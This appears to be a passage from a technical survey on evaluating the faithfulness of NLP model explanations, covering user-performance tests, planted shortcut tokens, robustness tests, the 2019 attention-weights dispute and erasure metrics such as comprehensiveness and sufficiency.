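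### How a false explanation can improve performance

Under the remaining guideline, an evaluation of faithfulness should not rely on how well users perform with the explanation. Measuring user performance is common in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) had trivia experts and novices play a quiz game with a computer teammate that explained its predictions in three ways. They judged the explanations by how much the players' performance improved.

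Lyu and colleagues consider this guideline similar to the one against human judgement and leave it out of the three they call most important. But a performance study does not require anyone to rate an explanation, so a researcher could avoid asking for opinions and still draw the wrong conclusion from the scores.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the problem with an imaginary system that produces fake heat-maps. The heat-maps mark random content words, such as nouns and adjectives, when the model is right, and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users perform better because they trust the answers with sensible-looking explanations and doubt the others, even though every heat-map is false.

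The argument still holds when the fake explanation is less than perfect. Suppose the model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. The fake explanation shows content words for 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, and punctuation for the rest. A user who accepts every answer shown with content words and reverses the others will keep 76 of the 80 right answers and correct 16 of the 20 wrong ones, raising the score from 80 to 92.

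| Content words shown when the model is right / wrong | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | User's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 20% | 76 | 16 | 92 |
| 70% / 40% | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| User ignores the explanations and accepts every answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |

In the second row, content words are still more common when the model is right, but the user does worse than someone who accepts every answer, because 24 of the 36 answers the user reverses were right. Reversing helps only if more than half of the reversed answers were wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore claim too much when they say that "any" correlation between plausibility and the model's performance will improve the user's performance.

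A weak correlation could still help someone who used it differently. Suppose the user worked through those 36 doubtful questions alone and got 75% of them right. Those 27 correct answers, added to the 56 already accepted, would make 83. The result depends on what users do when they doubt an answer, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of the explanation.

An explanation can also improve performance without any such correlation, by making people accept more of the answers. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People do little better than chance at this, whereas the linear classifier in the study was right 87% of the time. Showing people its predictions raised their accuracy by about 21% in relative terms. Adding a heat-map had a similar effect to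 telling people the classifier was highly accurate. Heat-maps of randomly chosen words also increased people's trust in the predictions.

With a classifier this good, people usually become more accurate just by trusting it more. Suppose, for illustration, that they accept 60% of its predictions, regardless of whether the predictions are right, and choose the opposite answer for the rest. They will be correct about 57% of the time. If a random heat-map leads them to accept 80%, they will be correct about 72% of the time. The test would credit the heat-map with a 15-percentage-point improvement, even though it contains no information about the classifier or the review.

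Faithful explanations don't necessarily improve people's performance. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) showed people an image, a strong model's prediction and one of several explanations. Some explanations came from the strong model, some from a model trained on misleading data, and some were random. None significantly changed people's accuracy, their trust in the predictions or their understanding of the model. A researcher who judged faithfulness by people's performance would have found no reason to prefer the strong model's explanations to the random ones.

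Performance is still a better measure of usefulness than satisfaction. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with "placebic" ones, which looked like explanations but told people nothing useful. People performed better with the actionable explanations, while the placebic ones were no better than no explanation. But both kinds left people equally satisfied with the system. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that usefulness is important to evaluate for some purposes, and object only to calling it faithfulness.

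### When people know how the model works

The argument against human judgement assumes that people don't understand the model. This is normally true of people who need the explanation, but an evaluator can choose a model whose workings they already know. Bastings and colleagues did this by planting shortcuts in the training data.

Bastings and colleagues added two new tokens, "#0" and "#1", to copies of real film reviews and online comments, and set the labels according to the tokens. In the simplest version, "#0" always meant one label and "#1" the other. In a harder version, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label. The altered texts made each dataset 20% larger. They then trained BERT and an older type of network on the original and altered texts together.

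They made two checks before testing any explanations. On new texts that all contained a shortcut, the networks labelled at least 99.7% correctly, so they had learned to use it. The same types of network, trained without the shortcuts, got 50% of these texts right, no better than guessing, so nothing else in the texts could have indicated the label. A faithful explanation method should therefore rank the planted tokens highest. If the order of two tokens matters and the method ranks only one of them in its top two, the method scores 0.5 on that text.

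Some popular versions of explanation methods did badly even on simple shortcuts, while one that others had considered too simplistic worked very well on BERT. Reading the explanations would not have shown this. On an ordinary film review, one method gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two gave it the lowest, and another ranked it in the middle. A developer who suspected that BERT was relying on names would have learned little from these scores, because nobody knew what role the name had played.

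A program does the scoring in this protocol, but a person could do it just as well by looking for the planted tokens. People can judge faithfulness when they know the right answer from how the model or its training data was built. Someone who knows about the planted tokens would mark down a highlight on "superb", however convincing it looked. The guideline therefore makes more sense as a ban on judgements based on a person's own view of the task than as a ban on all human judgement.

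The planted shortcuts also avoid the difficulty in Lundberg and Lee's study, where people knew the model but there was more than one accurate way to divide the credit. Bastings and colleagues only check whether the necessary tokens are ranked first. However, the test covers only a simple kind of reasoning. Lyu and colleagues point out that passing such a test doesn't guarantee faithful explanations in realistic cases, although failing it is a clear warning.

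*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people can help to measure faithfulness even without planted answers, if their tasks follow the model's actions closely enough. Its questionnaire removed the meaningful names of the model's features, so participants couldn't answer by judging what seemed sensible. The paper acknowledges that its results don't measure plausibility. Removing the names addresses the main way that approval enters a faithfulness test, but a wrong answer could still mean either that the explanation was inaccurate or that the participant couldn't follow it. Tests in which people use an explanation to predict a model's output have the same problem.

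Other researchers drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the guidelines. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that because there is no ground truth for faithfulness, existing tests of free-text explanations measure only self-consistency, or how well a model's answers and explanations fit together. In the paper's experiments, the existing tests gave widely different results on the same models and data.

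Planted shortcuts provide some ground truth, but most evaluators have to work with a model that someone else trained on ordinary text, for which there is little or no ground truth. They can keep human approval out of the test, but they still can't observe the model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem for this reason. Researchers have to use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions about what a model's behaviour reveals about its reasoning.

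## Comparing explanations across models and similar inputs

Many indirect tests of faithfulness check whether explanations are similar for two models that behave alike, or for two texts that one model treats alike. Jacovi and Goldberg stated the assumptions behind these tests, which earlier researchers had mostly left implicit. If either assumption fails, a faithful explanation method may do worse on the tests than an unfaithful one.

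### Two models with the same predictions

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Suppose models A and B give every text the same label. Under the assumption, they must reason in the same way, so an accurate account of A's reasoning is also accurate for B. If an explanation method highlights "superb" for A and "Spielberg" for B in the same text, at least one highlight is wrong and the method is unfaithful.

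Half of the assumption is true, since two models that carry out the same steps on the same text will produce the same output. The test relies on the other half, that the same outputs imply the same steps, and this is false for computer programs in general. One program might label a review by counting its positive and negative words and comparing the totals. Another might cross out one positive and one negative word at a time until one kind runs out. Both programs give every review the same label, but only the first computes totals.

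How much this matters depends on the form of explanation. A free-text explanation of the steps should differ between the two programs, but importance scores only describe how much each word mattered, which could reasonably be the same here. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) cites a rule others had proposed for such scores, that two networks should get identical scores if they give equal outputs for all inputs.

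In practice, evaluators can't check every input. Suppose the reviews in the test set that contain "superb" are the same ones that contain "Spielberg". A classifier that relies only on "superb" and one that relies only on "Spielberg" could then agree on the whole test set. A faithful method would highlight different words for the two classifiers and so fail the test.

Jacovi and Goldberg derive a second test from the model assumption. If the explanation is itself a model, such as a decision tree, it is unfaithful when its decisions differ from those of the model it explains. This test relies only on the safe part of the assumption, that different outputs imply different steps. A close match between decisions is much weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful, as the dispute over COMPAS showed.

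Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, based a test on the model assumption. They trained a smaller network to imitate each of their language models, then measured how well the importance scores for the original correlated with those for the copy. They expected the copy to have a similar decision mechanism because it had learned to mimic the original's behaviour. But this training rewards the copy for its outputs, and one copy had 4 layers where the original had 16, so it may well have computed the same outputs in fewer steps. A low correlation could therefore mean that the explanation method is unreliable or that the copy works differently. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, still lists this test and treats a low score as evidence against faithfulness.

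In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared models by their activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output, rather than by their predictions, because similar predictions can come from different reasoning. They used networks with the same architecture but different random starting values, along with untrained networks. For each pair of networks, they measured how much the activations and the importance scores differed on a given text. A good explanation method should give scores that differ more when the activations differ more.

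Comparing activations avoids treating equal predictions as proof of equal reasoning, but it assumes that the distance between activations measures difference in reasoning. That distance averages over all layers and neurons, so a neuron that had no effect on the decision counts as much as one that determined it. Two networks can also do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order, so their activations can be far apart even when their reasoning is the same.

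Kindermans and colleagues avoided most of this guesswork by building the second network from the first. Their first network classified images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer to cancel the change. A neuron in that layer computes w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If m is the shift, the adjusted constant is b − w·m, and the neuron's result stays the same:

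w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Everything the network computes after this point is also unchanged, so it is hard to argue that the two networks reason differently.

Some methods gave identical heat-maps for both networks, including the plain gradient, which measures how sharply the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. A popular variant that multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value gave different heat-maps. For example, a neuron with one pixel of value 0.8, a weight of 2 and a constant of 0 outputs 1.6, and the pixel's score is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. After the shift, the pixel's value is −0.2 and the constant is 2. The output is still 1.6, but the score is now −0.4, as if the pixel had counted against the output. Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift from a hand-drawn cat to force a heat-map of their choice onto a digit.

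Whether integrated gradients, a method that scores an input against a reference input, passed this test depended on the reference. It passed with an all-black image, although a shift in a checkered pattern made it fail. With an all-zero reference, it failed even without the checkered pattern. In the method's defence, zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the two heat-maps compare the input with different images. But a reader who sees only the heat-map can't tell which comparison it shows. This is a particular problem for text, where an all-zero reference is common and, as Kindermans and colleagues note, people can't easily check the result by eye.

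### One model and two similar texts

Under the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. So if two similar texts get similar outputs, the model's reasoning was similar for both, and a method that explains them very differently is unfaithful.

Suppose a classifier gives both "great film" and "superb film" a 0.88 probability of being positive. It relies on "great" in the first text. Because "superb" was rare in its training data, it relies on "film" in the second, since reviewers who wrote "film" tended to be more positive than those who wrote "movie". Changing "film" to "movie" would leave the first text at 0.88 and lower the second to 0.50. A faithful method highlights "great" in one text and "film" in the other, so it fails a test that requires similar explanations for similar inputs. A method that always highlights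 the adjective passes, although it is wrong about "superb film".

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure for tests of this kind. It looks for the small change in the input that alters the explanation most, relative to the size of the change:

L(x) = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here f(x) is the list of importance scores for input x, and the maximum is over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x. The double bars mean the length of the difference between two lists of numbers. If changing the input by 0.1 can change the scores by 0.5, the ratio is 5. No value is right for every purpose, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the measure to compare methods.

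In tests, small changes to the input could alter the explanations a great deal. One network predicted a dog's breed with a probability of 0.7308 from a photograph and 0.7307 from an almost indistinguishable copy, but the two heat-maps were remarkably different. LIME and SHAP were generally less stable than gradient-based methods. Some of LIME's instability may be due to chance, because it alters the input at random.

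The formula doesn't account for the model's output or how robust the model itself is. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should be robust when the model isn't, as with an image classifier that relies partly on background noise. They thought a developer looking for faults would probably want the explanation to include the noise. Someone who wanted to understand the subject as well as the model might want explanations more robust than the model. That may be a sensible preference, but such an explanation isn't faithful, because it leaves out something the model does.

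#### Why text is harder

Jacovi and Goldberg thought that robustness measures were difficult to apply in NLP because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. An evaluator could slightly change the numbers that represent a word inside the network, but the result usually wouldn't correspond to any word. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) still described most earlier work as limited to images. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggested a weaker robustness measure for discrete data, which compares only examples already in the test set. This is easy to compute, but a collection of film reviews rarely contains two that are nearly the same.

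The alternative is to swap whole words, which requires deciding which swaps leave the reasoning unchanged. Ding and Koehn used pairs such as "The nun bought the son a gift because" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because", where the next word is "she". They argued that the importance scores should match, since the genders follow the same pattern. They ran this test only on sentences built from templates, because suitable changes to natural text were too hard to generate.

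Even with this pair, a network might process "nun" quite differently from "woman", since "nun" is rarer and has religious associations. The claim that the reasoning stays the same is based on English grammar, and so on a person's idea of how to do the task. Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines were meant to keep such ideas out of faithfulness tests.

*On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) automated the search for similar texts. The program replaces a limited number of words with synonyms and accepts the new text only if the model's output changes by less than a set amount. It looks for the replacements that most disturb the ranking of words by importance. The stability score is the correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means they are identical.

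For BERT on sentences from film reviews, plain gradients scored 0.85 and LIME scored 0.46. On Yelp reviews, plain gradients scored 0.80 and LIME scored almost exactly 0. But when Yin and colleagues tested the methods by removing the words each ranked highest, LIME did better on both datasets, so a developer would choose a different method depending on the test.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a low stability score may be due to either the model or the explanation method. A high score isn't conclusive either, because a method that ranked words by their position in the sentence would get a perfect 1. Replacing a word with a single-word synonym leaves the positions unchanged.

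#### How often the reasoning changes

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested the prediction assumption directly. Earlier researchers had changed fewer than 10% of the words in a text, found that the importance scores changed considerably while the label did not, and concluded that LIME and integrated gradients were fragile. Ju and colleagues suspected that the model's reasoning had changed. They couldn't check this with an explanation method, because the reliability of those methods was in dispute.

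Ju and colleagues therefore trained a select-predict model, in which one part picks words from the input and a second part predicts the label from those words alone. If the selected words change, the second part has different information. On film-review sentences, the model picked 20% of the words and labelled 85.6% of the sentences correctly. They then replaced words with synonyms, looking for versions that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. They counted a synonym as the same word as the original.

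When Ju and colleagues replaced 10% of the words, 31.8% of the sentences had a version whose selection shared no words with the original selection. The figure rose to 50.5% when they replaced 20%. These are worst cases found by searching for them, and the sentences are short, so a selection often contains only about four words. A model that must rely on a few selected words may also be more erratic than one that reads everything. But the tests that Ju and colleagues were criticising also search for worst cases, so they have the same problem.

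Keeping the label the same is a weak safeguard because, as Ju and colleagues point out, a model with two labels would repeat its label half the time even if its reasoning were completely random. Yin and colleagues' limit on the change in output is stricter, but "great film" and "superb film" would still satisfy it. Ju and colleagues suggest testing explanation methods on models that have been made more robust and leaving out predictions the model is unsure of. Both steps make the assumption more believable, but the result may not apply to ordinary models.

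*Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) reverses the test. It uses small input changes that alter the model's output, on the assumption that a faithful explanation should change too. This assumption has a firmer basis, since a different output means that something in the computation changed, but the same words may still matter most. For example, if replacing "superb" with "splendid" flips the label, the adjective may be the most important word in both inputs.

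### The attention dispute of 2019

The best-known use of these assumptions was Jain and Wallace's dispute with Wiegreffe and Pinter over attention weights. They disagreed about both the word "explanation" and what an experiment would have to show. Their results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, but the reasoning behind the experiments is still useful to anyone planning a similar test.

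The main network was a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. The attention component gives each hidden state a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The network computes its prediction from the weighted sum of the hidden states.

Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention agreed with other measures of importance. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention weights and gradients was about 0.37. If there are no ties, attention and gradients therefore put about 68% of word pairs in the same order. For a simpler network, which processes each word separately before taking the weighted average, τ was about 0.65, or roughly 82% of pairs.

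Jain and Wallace did not regard gradients as the correct answer, and admitted that nobody knows how high the correlation should be. Irrelevant words also add noise to the ranking in long texts such as IMDB reviews, which average 179 words. Jain and Wallace replied that the same noise should have lowered the simpler network's correlation too. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing and criticized the rest.

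#### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace then tested whether changing the attention weights would change the prediction. They kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in output. For many texts the change was small, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. In one negative review, the word "waste" had a high attention weight, but shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006.

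They also searched, one text at a time, for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. This required two measures of distance. For predictions they used total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the differences in probability across the labels:

TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σ |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|

With two labels, this distance is the change in either label's probability. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.88, the distance is 0.02. For text classifiers, the search allowed a distance of at most 0.01.

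For attention weights they used Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each set of weights with the average of the two:

JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL(α₁ ‖ ᾱ) + ½ KL(α₂ ‖ ᾱ), where ᾱ = (α₁ + α₂)/2

KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the words. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.693), when no word has weight in both sets. For a two-word text, changing the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 gives a divergence of about 0.37.

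The search often got close to the maximum. For the negative review, it found weights that focused on "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same output, 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction. Hospital records that the network had labelled as showing diabetes were one notable exception. A few words in these records were strong evidence for the label, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

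Jacovi and Goldberg place this experiment under the prediction assumption because it pairs different explanations with similar decisions for each text. The fit is loose, since the text doesn't change and the new weights come from outside the network. Ju and colleagues instead group the work with attacks that replace the model being explained.

#### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar complaint. They argued that attention is not independent of the rest of the network, because the components that compute its weights are trained together with everything else. Jain and Wallace had cut this connection by inserting weights that no trained network had produced. They had also chosen these weights separately for each text, which gave them a lot of freedom.

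The other objection was that "existence does not entail exclusivity". A binary classifier reduces a whole review to one number, and many weightings of 179 hidden states can produce the same number. On this view, attention provides an explanation of the prediction, and finding another explanation doesn't make it false. Jain and Wallace had already conceded that there may be several plausible explanations, and that the attention component might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights.

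Wiegreffe and Pinter began their experiments by checking whether the networks needed attention, retraining them with the same weight on every word. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive examples that the network finds. On one of the two news datasets, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped both, reasoning that we can't learn much about a network's decisions from weights it doesn't need. F1 fell further on IMDb, from 0.902 to 0.879, and on the diabetes records, from 0.775 to 0.706.

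Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much its attention weights varied when no one was trying to change them. The weights varied surprisingly little on short film-review sentences but widely on the records of patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less impressive.

#### Training an adversary

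Their main experiment leaned on the model assumption. Instead of changing the weights for one text, they trained a whole second network, the adversary, to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. Training minimised this quantity, summed over the texts:

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The subscripts a and b stand for the adversary and the base network. The first term penalises predictions that differ from the base network's, and the second rewards attention that differs from it. λ sets how much the reward counts. Because the adversary uses one set of parameters for every review, its attention weights can't be tuned to each one.

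Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries with a range of values of λ. Some of the results for IMDb were:

| λ | F1 | Distance between predictions (TVD) | Divergence of attention (JSD, maximum 0.693) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.691 |

They highlighted the second row, which has the best F1 among adversaries with a divergence above 0.4. That adversary's predictions were barely further from the original model's than those of an adversary that wasn't trained to change its attention. The third row is arguably stronger evidence against attention as an explanation, since the divergence is close to the maximum and F1 has barely changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the search on single texts had considerably exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated, but accepted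 that adversaries exist for some tasks.

Under the model assumption, these adversaries would be enough to show that attention is unfaithful, at least to the extent that their predictions match the original's. If the assumption is false, an adversary may reach the same predictions as the original in a different way, and each model's attention weights could be accurate.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, repeated the experiment but were reluctant to draw conclusions from it, because an adversary that has to copy the original model's mistakes may be pushed towards similar attention. They also thought that without knowing which explanations were plausible for the dataset, it was impossible to tell whether very different weights were a reasonable alternative or a misleading explanation. This second concern brings plausibility back into the evaluation of faithfulness.

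#### The diagnostic model

Wiegreffe and Pinter last tested whether the adversary's attention weights were as useful as the original model's. They trained a simple network that processes each word without information about its neighbours, and made it use attention weights from outside the network. The scores below are F1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film-review sentences | IMDb |
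|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights worked better than those the simple network learned for itself. On IMDb, the weights from the adversary with λ = 0.001 were much worse than equal weights. This adversary's attention was further from the original's than in the result Wiegreffe and Pinter highlighted. The exception is Anemia, a set of hospital records, where the adversary's weights worked as well as the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggested that a few indicative words decide most of these cases, so the adversary had less scope to change its attention. Its weights were also closer to the original's than on the other datasets.

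This is good evidence that trained attention finds words informative about the task. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the simple network is a different model. Weights based on human rationales might also help that network without revealing anything about the LSTM. The adversary's weights could accurately record which hidden states the adversary used, even if they are of little use to a network that can't see context.

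#### What the dispute settled

Both sides eventually agreed that, for some of these networks and tasks, very different attention weights are compatible with nearly the same predictions, so nobody could safely present a heat-map of the weights as the only possible account of the decision. The extent of the problem depended on the dataset and on whether the alternative weights had to come from a trained network. Neither side settled whether a high weight on a word caused the prediction. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) concluded that Wiegreffe and Pinter had weakened the case against attention without showing that attention explains anything.

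Tutek and Šnajder gave a convincing reason why the weights were so easy to replace. In these networks, the score that is converted to a probability is a weighted average of the scores each hidden state would produce alone. If three hidden states would score 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9, any set of weights gives a score between 1.9 and 2.0, and a probability of 0.87 or 0.88. If the scores were 2, 0 and 0, moving most of the weight from the first hidden state to the second would change the prediction a lot.

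Hidden states in a BiLSTM can resemble the first case because each one carries information from the whole text. The state at "was" may already contain the effect of "waste". Tutek and Šnajder retrained the networks with a penalty for hidden states that differed too much from the word at their position. On IMDB, F1 fell slightly, from 88.3 to 87.1. Shuffling the weights then lowered F1 by 43.3 points, compared with 13.4 before retraining.

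Attention weights might therefore be faithful about which hidden states the network used but misleading about which words mattered. Wen and colleagues tested the claim about hidden states by estimating how much information each state carried about the output. In a BiLSTM with one common type of attention, more informative states tended to get higher weights, but the ranking became unreliable when the weights were close together.

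## Removing the highlighted words to test a highlight

A highlight on "superb" implies that the classifier relied on that word. To check this, an evaluator can delete the word and run the classifier again. Erasure tests like this one don't require a second model that reasons the same way or a second text that the model treats the same way. They instead assume that some parts of the input matter more than others to the model's reasoning, and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption.

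If each word contributes independently to the model's decision, deleting a word shows how important it is, whatever else the text contains. An evaluator can then delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and expect the decision to change, or delete the lowest-ranked words and expect it to stay the same. Jacovi and Goldberg noted that independence had been justifiably criticized as an assumption, and that they did not necessarily endorse the assumption themselves.

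### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

In the ERASER paper, DeYoung and colleagues turned erasure into two scores that are still in common use:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here x is the text, r is the highlighted words, and x \ r is the text without them. The label j is the model's prediction for the full text, and m(·)ⱼ is the probability the model gives to that label. Comprehensiveness is how much this probability falls when the highlighted words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only the highlighted words are kept, so lower is better. Since j is the model's own label and not the gold label, the scores apply to incorrect predictions as well as correct ones.

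The earlier classifier relies only on "Spielberg" and gives "A superb cast, directed by Spielberg" a 0.88 probability of being positive. A highlight on "Spielberg" has a comprehensiveness of 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38 and a sufficiency of 0, while a highlight on "superb" has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.38. These scores identify "Spielberg" as the faithful highlight without using human judgments of which highlight looks right.

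Importance scores need an extra step, because the evaluator has to decide how many of the top words count as the highlight. DeYoung and colleagues used the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. This lets annotators determine the length of the highlight, though not which words are in it. To avoid relying on one cut-off, they also averaged over several, and called the result the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

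AOPC = 1/(|B| + 1) · Σ [m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ rₖ)ⱼ], summed from k = 0 to |B|

B is a set of five bins, and r₁ to r₅ are the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. For a 200-word review, the test removes the top 2, 10, 20, 40 and then 100 words. At k = 0 the evaluator removes nothing, so the fall is zero, but it still counts as a sixth term in the average. If the probability falls by 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70 for the five bins, the sum is 1.95 and the AOPC is 1.95/6, or about 0.33. Averaging only those five falls would give 0.39. The sufficiency version keeps the top words instead of removing them.

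DeYoung and colleagues also reported scores for randomly ranked words, because the values depend on the model. They presented both metrics as a first proposal and said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question.

Papers now use several formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which tests language models after removing some of their attention layers, uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of words. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides comprehensiveness by the model's original confidence, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 scores 0.89 instead of 0.8. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* bases both scores on whether the predicted label changes. Its sufficiency score is 1 when the label stays the same, so higher is better for both metrics.

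Counting changed labels is simple, but it misses a fall in the predicted label's probability from 0.9 to 0.55. Wang and Wang add that it can go wrong even for a linear model, because removing an important input may leave the label unchanged, as it would with the corner pixel in their digit classifier.

### When two words do the same job

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 if a text contains "great" or "superb", and 0.1 otherwise. The input is "great superb film".

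| Highlight | Text without the highlight | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | "superb film" (0.9) | 0 | 0 |
| "great" and "superb" | "film" (0.1) | 0.8 | 0 |
| "film" | "great superb" (0.9) | 0 | 0.8 |
| all three words | nothing (0.1) | 0.8 | 0 |

An evaluator who removed one word at a time would see no change and might conclude that neither "great" nor "superb" mattered, although together they account for the whole 0.8. "Great" and "film" have the same comprehensiveness score and differ only in sufficiency. A highlight on "great" marks one real reason for the decision but omits another, so whether it counts as faithful depends on whether it was meant to be complete.

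The last row has the same scores as the correct highlight because a highlight that covers the whole text can't fail either test. Comparisons therefore have to control for length. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does this by altering the same number of words for every type of explanation it compares.

A score of 0 on both metrics is also ambiguous, because a model that ignores the text and always outputs 0.5 would get that score for any highlight. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) checks both metrics on models that should not have learned to associate any word or position with a label, and describes their use on such models as under-researched.

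The opposite problem arises when a model gives 0.9 only if "great" and "superb" are both present. Removing either one lowers the output by 0.8, so adding the two effects gives 1.6, twice the fall from removing both. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) point out that some related tests are impossible to pass when words interact. One requires each word's importance score to equal the fall from removing that word alone, and also requires the scores to add up to the total fall. For the first model, the scores for "great" and "superb" would both have to be 0 and yet add up to 0.8.

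Independence also fails in trained networks. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, took a network that answers questions about a passage and repeatedly removed the least important word from the question. In the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and became the least important after they removed one other word.

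According to Wang and Wang, features contribute independently only in linear models, where each one adds a fixed amount to the score. Even in those models, their effects on the probability are not independent. Suppose two words each add 3 to a score that is otherwise 0. The probability is 0.998 with both words, 0.953 with one and 0.5 with neither. Removing one word lowers the probability by about 0.045, but removing both lowers it by about 0.498. Evaluators who can see the raw score can avoid this problem by measuring how much the score falls instead.

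### Text the model never learned to read

Deleting words leaves fragments such as "cast directed by", which are unlike the texts in most training sets. The model still outputs a probability for them, but we may learn little from it about how the model processed the original sentence.

Feng and colleagues showed how odd these outputs can be by removing the least important words from an input for as long as the model kept its prediction. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. As a highlight, "did" would have a sufficiency of −0.13, better than the full question's 0. Across 200 such questions, people's F1 was 80.6 with the original wording and 31.7 with the reduced wording.

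The highlight "did" may be faithful even though it makes no sense to people, since the network may have barely used the question. The more serious concern is that the network's confidence is unreliable on reduced questions. Feng and colleagues attributed the result partly to overconfidence, because training had not taught the networks to assign low confidence to such inputs. When they trained the question-answering network to be less confident on reduced questions, the average length to which a question could be cut rose from 2.3 words to 5.0, while the network's performance on ordinary questions hardly changed (77.4 to 78.0). A highlight's sufficiency can therefore depend on model behaviour that ordinary use never reveals.

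An image experiment in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour reduced a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the first network couldn't use it.

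Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, were not satisfied with the usual statement of this objection. They argued that a given trained model's confidence clearly fell because the evaluator removed some words, and that whether it would have fallen in a model trained on texts with words removed is a question about a different model. Their own objection was that the scores depend on things nobody wants an explanation to reflect, such as the random numbers that training started from.

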